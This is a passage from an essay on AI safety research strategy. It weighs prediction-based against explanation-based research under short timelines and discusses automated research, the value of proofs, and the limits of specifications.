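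Under a mixed budget, researchers with an explanation would register a prediction about each new model's behaviour before its release, and others would register a forecast based only on earlier behaviour. If the explanation's predictions were repeatedly no better than the forecasts, as happened when Tang and colleagues compared using internal patterns with asking the teacher model a simple question, funders should move the money to another explanation or to more tests. This rule would also end research like ARC's, which may need many years before it produces any results about a released model, so a mixed budget would have to set some money aside for such work and judge it differently.

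### Short timelines and automated research

Both sides cite short timelines, the expectation that very capable AI will arrive soon. Nanda's team argues that if timelines are short, the first dangerous systems will probably resemble today's, which is a reason to do practical work on current models. Amodei argued that short timelines make interpretability urgent. In the coin model, less time lowers the chance of finishing the perfect machine, which favours prediction. But if capabilities grow faster, developers have less time to observe each system before the next arrives, which raises q and favours explanation.

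The two effects can nearly cancel out. With a 20 per cent chance of finishing and q at 60 per cent, the easy machine is right 69 per cent of the time and the perfect one 60 per cent. If q rises to 80 per cent, the easy machine's figure falls to 59 per cent and the perfect one's stays at 60. These are poor odds for an important decision with either machine. Short timelines may therefore support MIRI's turn to policy better than either research budget.

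AI systems that do research could change how likely each position's research is to succeed. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers are good evidence for the prediction side, because they made quick progress on failures that a benchmark could grade. Resolution is betting that theory will benefit even more. It argues that principled ideas help researchers decide which automated work is worth pursuing, and that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". That number is a slogan, but proofs do have a real advantage. A small, trusted program can check a proof of any length, so people need not trust the AI system that wrote it. Dalrymple adds that cheating is much harder with a proof, because it has to cover every case and not just the ones in a test.

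The checker can't establish whether the theorem is the right one, though. An AI system might prove that a payment program never sends money to an account on a list of known criminals, when the real danger is a criminal who isn't on the list. Ammann notes that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine carefully. Automated experiments have the same problem with benchmarks. The problem may be manageable for a firewall, because engineers can state fairly exactly what should never happen, but nobody can yet state exactly what it would mean for a model never to deceive its user.

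Automation also helps theory only if it speeds up theory more than it speeds up AI development. Suppose a usable theory would take ten more years of human work and dangerous systems are five years away. If automation makes both kinds of research five times as fast, the theory takes two years and the systems arrive in one. To finish first, theorists would have to work more than ten times as fast. Funders can help speed up theory relative to AI development by giving safety researchers more computing power and earlier access to new models, but AI companies decide how much of their automated research goes toward making the next model more capable.
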